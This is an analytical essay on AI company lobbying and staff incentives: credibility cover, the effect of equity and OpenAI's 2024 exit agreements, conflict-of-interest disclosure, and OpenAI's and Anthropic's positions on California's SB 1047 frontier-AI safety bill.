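The team's place in the company adds to the suspicion. In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded the group led by Miles Brundage, then a senior policy researcher, and moved its economists under a new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, according to Fortune (2024). Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whom Gizmodo describes as an expert in damage control. The economists therefore ultimately answer to the executive responsible for OpenAI's relations with governments. OpenAI still files some of the team's work under "Global Affairs" on its website,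 including *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026). None of this proves that Lehane altered or blocked a finding.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Spokesperson Rob Friedlander said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji, and that this work covers disruption as well as benefits. In an internal message, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that as the leading company putting AI into the world "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". OpenAI also brings in university economists part-time to lead their own work.

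Friedlander's reply doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a team can publish more papers overall while dropping the unwelcome ones. Kwon's message could mean either that researchers should offer solutions alongside problems or that they should avoid findings that hurt the company. A list of the projects that staff proposed and managers turned down would settle much of this.

Reassuring research can also be right. 杨 reported in *AI会带来失业？* that Chatterji told central bankers in Sintra, Portugal, in 2026 that mass job losses from AI had not happened. Researchers at the European Central Bank had also seen no sign of large-scale layoffs. The reports don't suggest that Cunningham joined OpenAI to prevent a catastrophe, so the episode is better evidence of how a company can draw researchers into advocacy than of what happens to safety-motivated staff.

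Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large amounts of white-collar work, and David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, accused the company of "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering". Publishing bad news can also help a company's lobbying, so it doesn't prove independence.

Critics who fear catastrophe say that Anthropic's lobbying is milder than its employees' beliefs. In an essay, Carlsmith puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits and says that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. One reader replied online that many Anthropic employees seem to agree, but that these beliefs don't appear to guide the company's official lobbying. The reader suggested that employees ask the policy team whether it shares these beliefs and plans to tell policymakers.

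Critics had raised a similar complaint about Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder. At a forum in May 2024, Senator Cory Booker asked Clark an open-ended question about policy priorities. Clark called for tests to keep dangerous technologies off the market and said existing laws could mostly handle the rest. He said the greatest risk was that America would fail to use AI. He didn't mention extinction or AI systems escaping human control.

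Anthropic's defenders reply that employees disagree about the risks, so the company can't present Carlsmith's estimate as everyone's. They add that a senator who would dismiss talk of extinction might still fund tests for weapons misuse, and that those tests would also help against other dangers. They also point out that Anthropic has since published a post on AI systems that improve themselves and on slowing development, with a commitment to discuss with policymakers how to verify a slowdown. The argument about the senator is the weakest in the long run, because if the people closest to the technology always describe the risks in terms a senator will accept, the senator can't tell how worried they are.

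### Friends outside the company hold back

Company policy teams often recruit from the research institutes and campaign groups that would otherwise be their critics. People still at those organizations may go easier on a former colleague than on a lobbyist they don't know. They may also want information, funding or a job from the company. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about asking a small group at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, whether they had ever had ties to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and finding that a large share had.

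*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that most academic computer scientists have worked for a big technology company or taken money from one. It faults one prominent call for evidence-based AI policy for leaving readers unaware of some authors' conflicts of interest. Companies can benefit from such ties without changing anyone's opinion. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that a company can support people whose sincere beliefs already suit it.

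Some writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk post, want outsiders to discount company policy work as they would ordinary corporate lobbying. They argue that building leading AI systems costs so much that a company must satisfy investors and suppliers of computing power, who expect the largest possible profit. Technical safety work can survive this pressure because safer products often sell better, but a binding external rule exists to stop the company from doing something it might otherwise find profitable. Management can veto a proposal for such a rule, cut the budget of the team behind it, or rely on staff to sense what is unwelcome and not propose it. In most other industries, people who leave a campaign group for a corporate lobbying team meet suspicion, but in AI they keep the standing of independent experts while they promote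 their employer's interests.

The argument is a strong one against giving company staff special trust, but it goes too far if it means that nothing they say is informative. A company that wants to avoid audits will call them unworkable whether or not they are, so that claim is weak evidence. If the same company tells a senator that its own models can help people build weapons, the claim is more credible because it could lead to regulation of the company. A listener still has to ask who would gain from that regulation, since Philip Morris backed federal tobacco regulation while it was the market leader. Managers who want to maximize profit also have some choice about what to support, because they rarely know which position on a bill would earn the most.

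It is hard to say how much outside allies hold back their criticism. The same forums contain harsh criticism of Anthropic's lobbying, which suggests that some people speak out despite their friendships. Some critics there say that policy people in Washington and Brussels describe Anthropic as more hostile to regulation in private than in public, but their sources declined to go on the record. The sources may have feared losing access, or the claim may be wrong. Wei and colleagues do report, citing press coverage, that many companies that publicly back AI regulation are much less supportive in private.

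### An illustrative estimate

Someone considering a job offer can weigh these effects against the chance of improving the company's position. The following example uses invented numbers to show the calculation. For one bill, keeping a strong audit requirement is a gain of 100 units, and a harmful amendment that succeeds because of the employee's credibility is a loss of 100. There is a 20% chance that the vote is close enough for the company's stance to decide it.

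If the vote is that close, the candidate has a 20% chance of winning the internal argument for audits, and the likely replacement has a 5% chance. The candidate also has a 15% chance of supplying the credibility that gets a harmful amendment through. The replacement, who is less well known, has a 5% chance. The net effect of taking the job is then:

close vote × [(candidate's influence − replacement's influence) × gain − (candidate's cover − replacement's cover) × loss]

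= 0.20 × [(0.20 − 0.05) × 100 − (0.15 − 0.05) × 100] = 0.20 × (15 − 10) = +1 unit

The candidate's chance of being pivotal is 20% of 20%, or 4%, against 1% for the replacement. The chance of lending decisive credibility is 3% against 1%. The job breaks even if the candidate's chance of winning the internal argument falls from 20% to 15%, so a fairly small overestimate of one's own persuasiveness is enough to make taking the job a mistake. The table changes one input at a time.

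| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Net effect across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate wins the internal argument | 20% | 5% to 50% | −2 to +7 |
| Replacement wins it | 5% | 0% to 20% | +2 to −2 |
| Candidate lends decisive credibility | 15% | 5% to 50% | +3 to −6 |
| Replacement lends it | 5% | 0% to 15% | 0 to +3 |
| Size of the gain | 100 | 50 to 200 | −0.5 to +4 |
| Size of the loss | 100 | 50 to 200 | +2 to −1 |
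| Chance that the vote is close | 20% | 5% to 40% | +0.25 to +2 |

The candidate's influence and the cover they give the company affect the result most, each moving it by nine units. Their ranges are wide because nobody has measured either one, and supporters and critics of these jobs disagree mainly about which is larger. The chance of a close vote never changes the result's sign, because it multiplies both the benefit and the harm. The job matters more at a more powerful company, but that doesn't make it a better or worse idea.

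Who would otherwise take the job matters most in extreme cases. If the runner-up would win internal arguments just as often but has no public reputation, the well-known candidate does harm by accepting, because they only add credibility to the company's lobbying. A stubborn candidate unknown to senators does the most good, though such people may find it harder to get hired or to be heard by management. Fame probably increases both a person's influence inside the company and the cover they give it.

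The sum also leaves out what the candidate would achieve elsewhere. If a think tank job would be worth two units, the company job is the better choice only if the candidate's chance of winning the internal argument reaches 25%. Before accepting, a candidate can ask which positions the company's policy staff have changed, and what happened the last time they objected to a letter. Employees can reduce the cover they give the company by declining to present positions they oppose, but if they refuse often, their manager may stop asking for their advice.

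## How company shares affect judgement and credibility

The estimate also leaves out pay. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so an analyst who persuades management to accept a costly law may lose money. Owning shares could bias the analyst's judgement. If the company can take the shares away, even an analyst with sound judgement could be afraid to speak. Legislators may also discount a shareholder's testimony, even when the analyst judges well and speaks freely. These problems need different remedies, and some remedies for one make another worse.

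### From a grant to money in the bank

Technology start-ups usually pay a cash salary plus equity that vests, meaning that employees earn it over time, as Lessin explains in *Why Tech Comp is Broken and Ideas To Fix It*. Early employees tend to get options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed at the start. Later ones tend to get restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares when they vest. A common American schedule lasts four years, with nothing vesting until the end of the first. Someone who leaves halfway through loses about half the grant.

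Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. Employees generally wait for a tender offer, a sale the company arranges in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. The company decides when to hold one and who may take part. OpenAI hasn't listed on a stock exchange, so its staff still depend on these sales. Some Anthropic employees also sold shares privately to investors before their company listed, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

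Listing gives shares a public price and eventually lets holders sell them on any trading day, but employees usually have to wait out a lock-up first, a period in which existing holders agree not to sell. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on November 18, 2026, and most existing holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). The lock-up ends in stages. Non-founder directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and further batches follow from mid-December. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Most state legislatures open their sessions in January, so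 many of Anthropic's policy staff will be working on the first bills of 2027 while holding shares they can't yet sell.

### What a 5% change in the share price is worth

Suppose an Anthropic policy analyst holds 20,000 vested shares, an invented figure. At $83 each, they are worth $1.66 million before tax. A new law that lowers the share price by 5%, or $4.15, costs the analyst $83,000. The analyst gains the same amount if the law raises the price by 5%, perhaps because it burdens smaller rivals more. Staff who hold shares therefore have a reason to favour whichever law helps the company, which isn't always the weakest law.

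When a share price changes, the value of an option on those shares changes by a larger percentage. An option to buy at $60 is worth $23 to someone who uses it when the shares trade at $83. If the share price falls 5%, the option is worth $18.85, which is 18% less.

The analyst would lose more than $83,000 on an ordinary bad day in the market. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and $88.91 on their second, which would have cost the analyst about $165,000. The analyst also has little control over the law. In the invented example at the end of the last section, the candidate had a 4% chance of deciding a bill's fate by winning an internal argument. The expected personal cost is therefore 4% of $83,000, or $3,320, and it is hard to imagine someone who fears human extinction changing sides for that amount.

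Most bills are also unlikely to cut Anthropic's value by 5%. Canelakes puts that value at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting all the shares the company has promised to issue, so a 5% fall would be about $75 billion. A yearly audit costs far less, though a law that stopped the company from training more powerful models might cost more. Shares should therefore create only a mild conflict of interest over audits and incident reports, but a severe one over proposals to slow or halt development. Those proposals matter most to many of the people who took these jobs because they feared catastrophe.

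### Judgement that drifts towards the employer's interest

These calculations assume that people weigh money consciously. Critics are usually more worried that someone with $1.66 million invested in a company will slowly come to find its arguments convincing. Nobody seems to have measured this among AI policy staff, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

The largest body of evidence is about medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It is a review for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 other studies favoured a treatment, about 64 of every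 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51).

The usual checks on method did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Something similar could happen in a company's policy research. An outside reviewer might find no mistake in a paper on the cost of audits, because the slant is in the choice of question or the wording of the summary.

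Lundh and colleagues compared studies by who funded them, so their findings are better evidence about working for a company than about owning part of it. An analyst who sold every share would still work for the company. Companies may also choose to fund trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, which would produce some of the gap without bias. But policy work probably leaves more room for wishful thinking than drug trials do, because a claim that a bill is "unworkable" can't be checked against anything like patients' recovery.

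Anthropic itself treats a lack of financial interest as a safeguard. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in order to go public, describes the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the board, as "financially disinterested". It is hard to see why shares would threaten a trustee's judgement about directors but not a policy analyst's judgement about bills. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company also asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question may put off people who mainly want the money, but it can't detect a bias that candidates don't know they have, or one that develops after they join.

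### OpenAI's exit agreements

Shares can also keep people quiet without changing what they believe. The clearest case became public on May 17, 2024, when *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It forbade them ever to criticise the company or to reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI offered them nothing for their silence beyond the equity they had already earned.

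Vox published more of the terms five days later. Under the founding documents of the company that handled OpenAI's equity, departing employees would lose their vested equity unless they signed a general release within 60 days. The documents also let the company cancel the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. In two cases the exit papers expired after only seven days. When one employee asked for another week to get legal advice, a representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another employee, who asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

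One departing employee refused the first set of papers and looked for a lawyer. OpenAI then sent new papers under which he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Because the company was private, he might have had no other way to sell his shares, so this was nearly as serious as cancelling them. It also let OpenAI keep saying, truthfully, that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Most former employees gave in and signed. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

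When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement that would have restricted his criticism of the company. Salib (2024) noted in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that he had worked on its governance team and quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than people). He estimated that the equity he was giving up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say, but he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

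After Piper's report, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised the next day. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity and said he hadn't known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier. But Vox had obtained a separation letter stating the 60-day rule, signed by Kwon, and founding documents signed by Altman in April 2023. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge.

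The signatures don't settle what Altman knew, because busy executives sign documents they haven't read closely. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later alleged in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about what he knew. Markov worked for Anthropic by then, and the declaration supported a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

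OpenAI changed the terms within a week. On May 23 it told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. At that point OpenAI had not promised to let all former employees sell in tender offers regardless of whether they had signed. That summer, Anthropic said it was removing the non-disparagement terms it had used in some severance agreements.

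OpenAI's threat to cancel shares worked without the company having to cancel any, but it is harder to tell how much criticism it prevented. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one former employee recalled assuming, when signing, that OpenAI couldn't really mean to punish true and reasonable statements. Others may have taken the agreement literally, and they could not say so while it was in force.

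A listed company has less of this power, because once the lock-up ends and the shares are in an employee's own brokerage account, a manager can't decide who gets to sell. But the company can still dismiss employees, who then lose whatever hasn't vested. Some speak out anyway. In September 2026, two months before the listing, Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger was backing the warnings of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, also publicly supported Coxon. All three were technical researchers, whom companies struggle to replace. A state lobbyist who did the same would probably take a bigger risk.

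### When a legislator discounts a shareholder

Even if the analyst's judgement is sound and the company has threatened nobody, a senator who learns about the $1.66 million may disbelieve the analyst's true warning that one clause of the audit bill can't work. The bill may then pass with a flaw that the analyst could have helped to fix. The same distrust also limits the cover the analyst can give the company, because the senator is less likely to accept a harmful amendment that the analyst endorses.

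There is little direct evidence that owning shares makes policy staff less credible. Anthropic lost allies around the time of its listing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Anthropic replied that it remains true to its aim of showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. The protesters outside its offices on the day of the listing were demanding a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI, so they would presumably have objected just as strongly if the staff had owned no shares.

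### Disclosure

Policy staff could tell legislators what company shares they own. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the effect of such disclosure with students who guessed the value of coins in jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly from a distance, and advisers who had looked more closely sent them a suggested figure. The guessers and some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, but other advisers earned more when it was too high. Only some of the guessers whose advisers had this conflict of interest knew about it.

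Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The guessers' estimates averaged about $14, $17 and $18 respectively. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggested that after disclosure advisers may feel free to exaggerate because the listener has been warned, or may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect.

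A senator is better placed than those students to judge such advice. The senator already knows who employs the analyst, hears from the bill's supporters too, and can stop listening to a lobbyist who misleads the office. The students' advisers also knew that every extra dollar the students guessed could raise their own pay, whereas the analyst's testimony may not affect the share price at all. But the senator, like the students, has trouble knowing how much to discount the advice. Hearing "I own shares in my employer" doesn't help much. It would help more if the analyst said roughly how much stock they own and whether the position under discussion would raise or lower its value.

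Legislatures don't generally require witnesses to disclose their shareholdings. The US House of Representatives requires witnesses from outside government to submit a CV and to disclose related federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, from the past 36 months. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The rule doesn't cover shares, and the Senate has no equivalent rule for all its committees. Lobbying registers show who employs a lobbyist but usually not what the lobbyist owns. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish a rule requiring policy staff to disclose their holdings when they testify.

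Anthropic considered making ordinary employees sell through trading plans set up in advance, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Such plans make it harder for an analyst to sell just before the company announces an unpopular position on a bill, but the analyst would still want the share price to be high.

### Recusal, selling and giving shares away

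US law makes it a crime for federal executive-branch officials to work on particular matters that affect their own finances, with exceptions for small holdings. A company can't copy that rule for its policy team, because almost every bill the team handles could affect the company's value. It could instead have someone without shares review its positions on catastrophic-risk laws. Anthropic's trustees are an obvious choice, although their main power is over board membership, not letters to legislators.

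Selling the shares removes the owner's direct interest in the price. One former OpenAI employee sold all their OpenAI equity to avoid a real or apparent conflict with the work of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Selling is harder for current employees because lock-ups restrict sales and new shares keep vesting. Companies could instead pay policy staff entirely in cash, as long as any bonus did not depend on the share price. Lessin recommends that technology companies rely less on equity and more on cash bonuses, though as a remedy for problems with pay in general. Selling also makes an employee more credible, which increases any cover they give the company.

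Giving shares away changes the incentive less than it seems to. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme, Canelakes reports, and the company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each that newer employees pledge. Suppose the analyst with 20,000 shares pledges half of them and qualifies for the higher rate. Charities will then receive 40,000 shares. A 5% fall in the price now costs the charities $166,000 and the analyst $41,500, or $207,500 in total, compared with $83,000 before the pledge. An analyst who expects the donations to save lives may find the charities' loss harder to ignore than a personal one.

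The pledge shows that the analyst isn't simply trying to get rich, which may reassure a senator. A pledge that can be withdrawn is weaker evidence of this. Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, but the company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund much AI safety work through Coefficient Giving, went further and moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, according to AsiaOne. The nonprofit still has more to spend if Anthropic does well.

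### Whether wealth frees people to speak

Some people expect shares to eventually have the opposite effect, because an employee who has sold a million dollars' worth can resign over a letter to a senator without worrying about the mortgage. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo raised the possibility of mass departures in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*. The argument fits early employees best, because they have had the longest to accumulate shares and most came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan.

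The best-known critics didn't wait to cash in their shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he expected that to lose him most of his family's wealth, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before the listing. They may be unusually brave, and more cautious colleagues could still speak out after selling their shares. Most Anthropic employees won't be able to sell until spring 2027 or later. If policy staff then sell and stay quiet, fear of losing money was probably not their main reason for silence. If they leave in large numbers, the public may learn more about the company's lobbying, but fewer people inside will be left to argue for the audit bill.

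## Company positions on California's SB 1047 in 2024

On February 7, 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill much like the audit bill in the earlier examples. Several companies' letters about it became public. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told the governor that the bill would probably do more good than harm, but never formally supported it. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

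### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further to adapt it) counted as a developer under the bill only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) said that no model this advanced was yet known to exist.

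The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model that committed serious crimes with little human supervision. The bill also covered other harms of similar gravity.

The bill required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol that described its tests and safeguards. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and show the full version to the state's attorney general on request. It had to assess the model before release, and could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From January 2026, it also had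 to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

SB 1047 would have required developers to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that ran very large computing clusters would have had to check the identity and purpose of any customer who bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The bill would also have barred developers from punishing employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner.

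The attorney general could sue to enforce these requirements. A court could fine a developer up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model with a computing cost of $200 million, the maximum fines were $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for later ones. These fines applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Otherwise, the attorney general could ask for an injunction ordering the developer to stop or correct the violation.

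### From introduction to veto

The Senate passed its version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. In June, the Assembly committee called the requirements "not onerous" because they largely matched what developers already claimed to do. Industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. Its sponsors, the groups that promoted it, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

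Opposition from Democrats in Congress came later. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7 that she rarely commented on state bills and hadn't expected this one to move so quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed the bill.

On August 15 the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with large amendments, several of which Anthropic had asked for. Wiener told KQED that the changes were meant largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom while the state had a huge budget deficit, and he denied that they made it weak. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

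Newsom's veto message objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He then convened a working group on the most advanced models, and Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

On August 21, six days after the amendments, OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing SB 1047. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, signed the letter. He supported the aim of developing AI safely but argued that the federal government should regulate the most powerful models, because weapons risks are a matter of national security and federal agencies have more of the scarce expertise. He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States against China, and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs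 out of California.

Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, though Kwon did object to giving state bodies responsibility for weapons risks. Kwon didn't ask for any amendment or identify a duty that OpenAI couldn't meet. He objected to state regulation as such, which left Wiener nothing to negotiate over.

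The federal alternative also proved fragile. In August, Kwon pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, voluntary commitments and several bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, including one to establish the US AI Safety Institute in law. President Trump revoked the executive order five months later. OpenAI couldn't have known this would happen, but it was clearly possible that a new president would revoke the order.

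Google and Meta also sent lawmakers long letters against the bill. The Markup (2024) reported that industry opponents warned of damage to start-ups and to open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Meta had a direct interest in the open-source argument because it released its models this way. The companies wrote little about the protections for whistleblowers, and Google declined to discuss them when The Markup asked. Microsoft also wrote to lawmakers but told KQED it hadn't taken a position.

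Elon Musk, who ran xAI, publicly backed the bill, and xAI's head of legal, Rob Keele, later signed a statement supporting it. xAI expected to build models large enough to fall under the bill, so Musk was endorsing rules that would burden his own company. He was also suing OpenAI and had reasons to welcome rules that its managers disliked.

### What Anthropic asked for in July

Anthropic (2024) sent its support-if-amended letter on July 23 to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee. Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, signed it. Dempsey wrote that AI would probably be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to prevent it. Anthropic would support the bill if the committee made every change Anthropic requested, but "may or may not" support it if the committee made only some of them.

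Most of the main requests followed from one idea Dempsey called deterrence. The state would require each developer to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but the developer would decide what went into the plan. A poor plan would make the developer more likely to be held liable if a catastrophe happened. Dempsey argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting a scaling policy and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product.

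The June version of SB 1047 let the attorney general seek fines for violations that had harmed nobody. Anthropic's first request was to limit enforcement before harm to cases where a developer had failed to write, publish or follow a safety plan, had made false statements about it, or had created an imminent catastrophic risk. The final bill limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, but let the attorney general seek an injunction for any violation.

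This was the most important concession, and it weakened the bill. Under the June version, a developer that skipped half the tests in its published plan could be fined even if the model it released caused no harm. Under the final version, the attorney general could in that case only ask a court to make the developer run the tests. Anthropic's version listed failure to follow a plan as grounds for enforcement, so the legislature may have weakened this part of the bill more than Anthropic asked.

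The weakened bill still let the state act before a disaster. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, wrote that the attorney general could now seek an injunction only after a catastrophic event, but the final text contains no such limit. Nathan Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that courts would have applied California's ordinary rule, under which a wrongful act must threaten irreparable injury. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so he had reason to present the changes as modest.

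Anthropic also wanted the state to stay out of the content of safety plans. The June version required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final bill required "reasonable care", the standard courts already use in negligence cases. This duty was easier to meet, since no developer can be sure how a new kind of model will behave, and probably easier for a judge to apply. But the legislature kept a list of required contents for each plan and the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. Anthropic's approach would have let companies decide what their plans contained and relied on the threat of liability to deter dangerous releases.

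The legislature adopted the liability clause that Anthropic proposed in exchange. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider how good its plan was, how closely it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of similar developers. The clause strengthened the bill against careless companies and gave careful ones a better defence. But it still depended on someone suing after the damage was done, and a company might not be able to pay claims for thousands of deaths.

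Anthropic also asked for the bill to drop the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency that would have accredited auditors, reviewed companies' certifications and advised the attorney general on violations. It argued that the agency would have vague powers and no experience of building frontier models. The legislature removed the division but gave three of its jobs to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The amended bill made the rules for auditors, previously only guidance, binding and subject to approval by a nine-member board.

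Without the Division, California would have lacked a body of specialists who could notice problems early, although nobody knows how good they would have been or whether the state could have afforded them. In return, the public would have been able to read redacted versions of developers' plans and audit reports, which developers would have had to publish instead of sending to the Division.

The June version of the bill required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform price schedules and banned unlawful discrimination in setting prices. Anthropic objected that these rules didn't belong in the bill, and lawmakers removed them entirely. The objection seems fair, since the rules would have done little to prevent catastrophe, whatever their merits for competition.

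The legislature refused Anthropic's request to drop the checks on customers of large computing clusters, which Anthropic argued federal requirements already covered. Removing the checks would have weakened the bill, because they could reveal a secretive developer that had published no plan. The checks would also have burdened Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that rents out computing power. Critics see that burden as the reason for the request, but Anthropic's letter alone isn't enough to tell whether they are right.

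The other main request that largely failed was Anthropic's proposal to narrow whistleblower protection. Anthropic wanted to protect only employees who reported false statements about a safety plan or failures to follow it, and to exclude contractors' staff. It feared that broader wording would encourage people to leak trade secrets over matters unrelated to catastrophe. The final bill protected anyone who reasonably believed that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. It covered contractors who helped assess or manage such risks, though developers could let contractors' staff use the developer's own reporting channel. Under Anthropic's wording, the bill would not have protected an engineer who thought the plan itself was dangerously weak, although other California law might have helped.

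Anthropic listed about ten smaller changes too. The table gives the main ones.

| Anthropic's smaller request | Final bill | Likely effect of the request |
|---|---|---|
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Refused | Weaker: the state would learn of danger later |
| Remove the threat of perjury charges | Adopted | Slightly weaker: other law on false documents still applied |
| Stop expecting exact, repeatable test plans before training | Partly adopted: developers record the tests before release | More workable: tests change during training |
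| Publish a redacted safety plan | Adopted | Stronger: outsiders could read it |
| Delete the catch-all for other grave harms | Refused | Weaker but clearer |
| Exempt fine-tuning that costs under $10 million, or under 10% of the original model's cost if that is more | Partly adopted: $10 million | More workable for small developers |
| Replace deletion of a model, as a penalty, with secure storage | Deletion no longer named as a remedy | More workable: the model could be kept under guard |

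### The August letter

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on August 21, the same day as OpenAI's letter. This time the chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed. He placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. He wrote that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he said Anthropic was not certain of this. He still worried about unclear rules for auditors and the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before harm occurred, but thought the burdens would be manageable if the state acted sensibly.

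Amodei contradicted OpenAI on the main question, which was whether to leave the issue to the federal government. He agreed that national security might in theory be best handled federally, but doubted that Congress would act in time. Anthropic would have had to obey the bill, so its statement to the governor that compliance was feasible undercut the warnings of an exodus from California.

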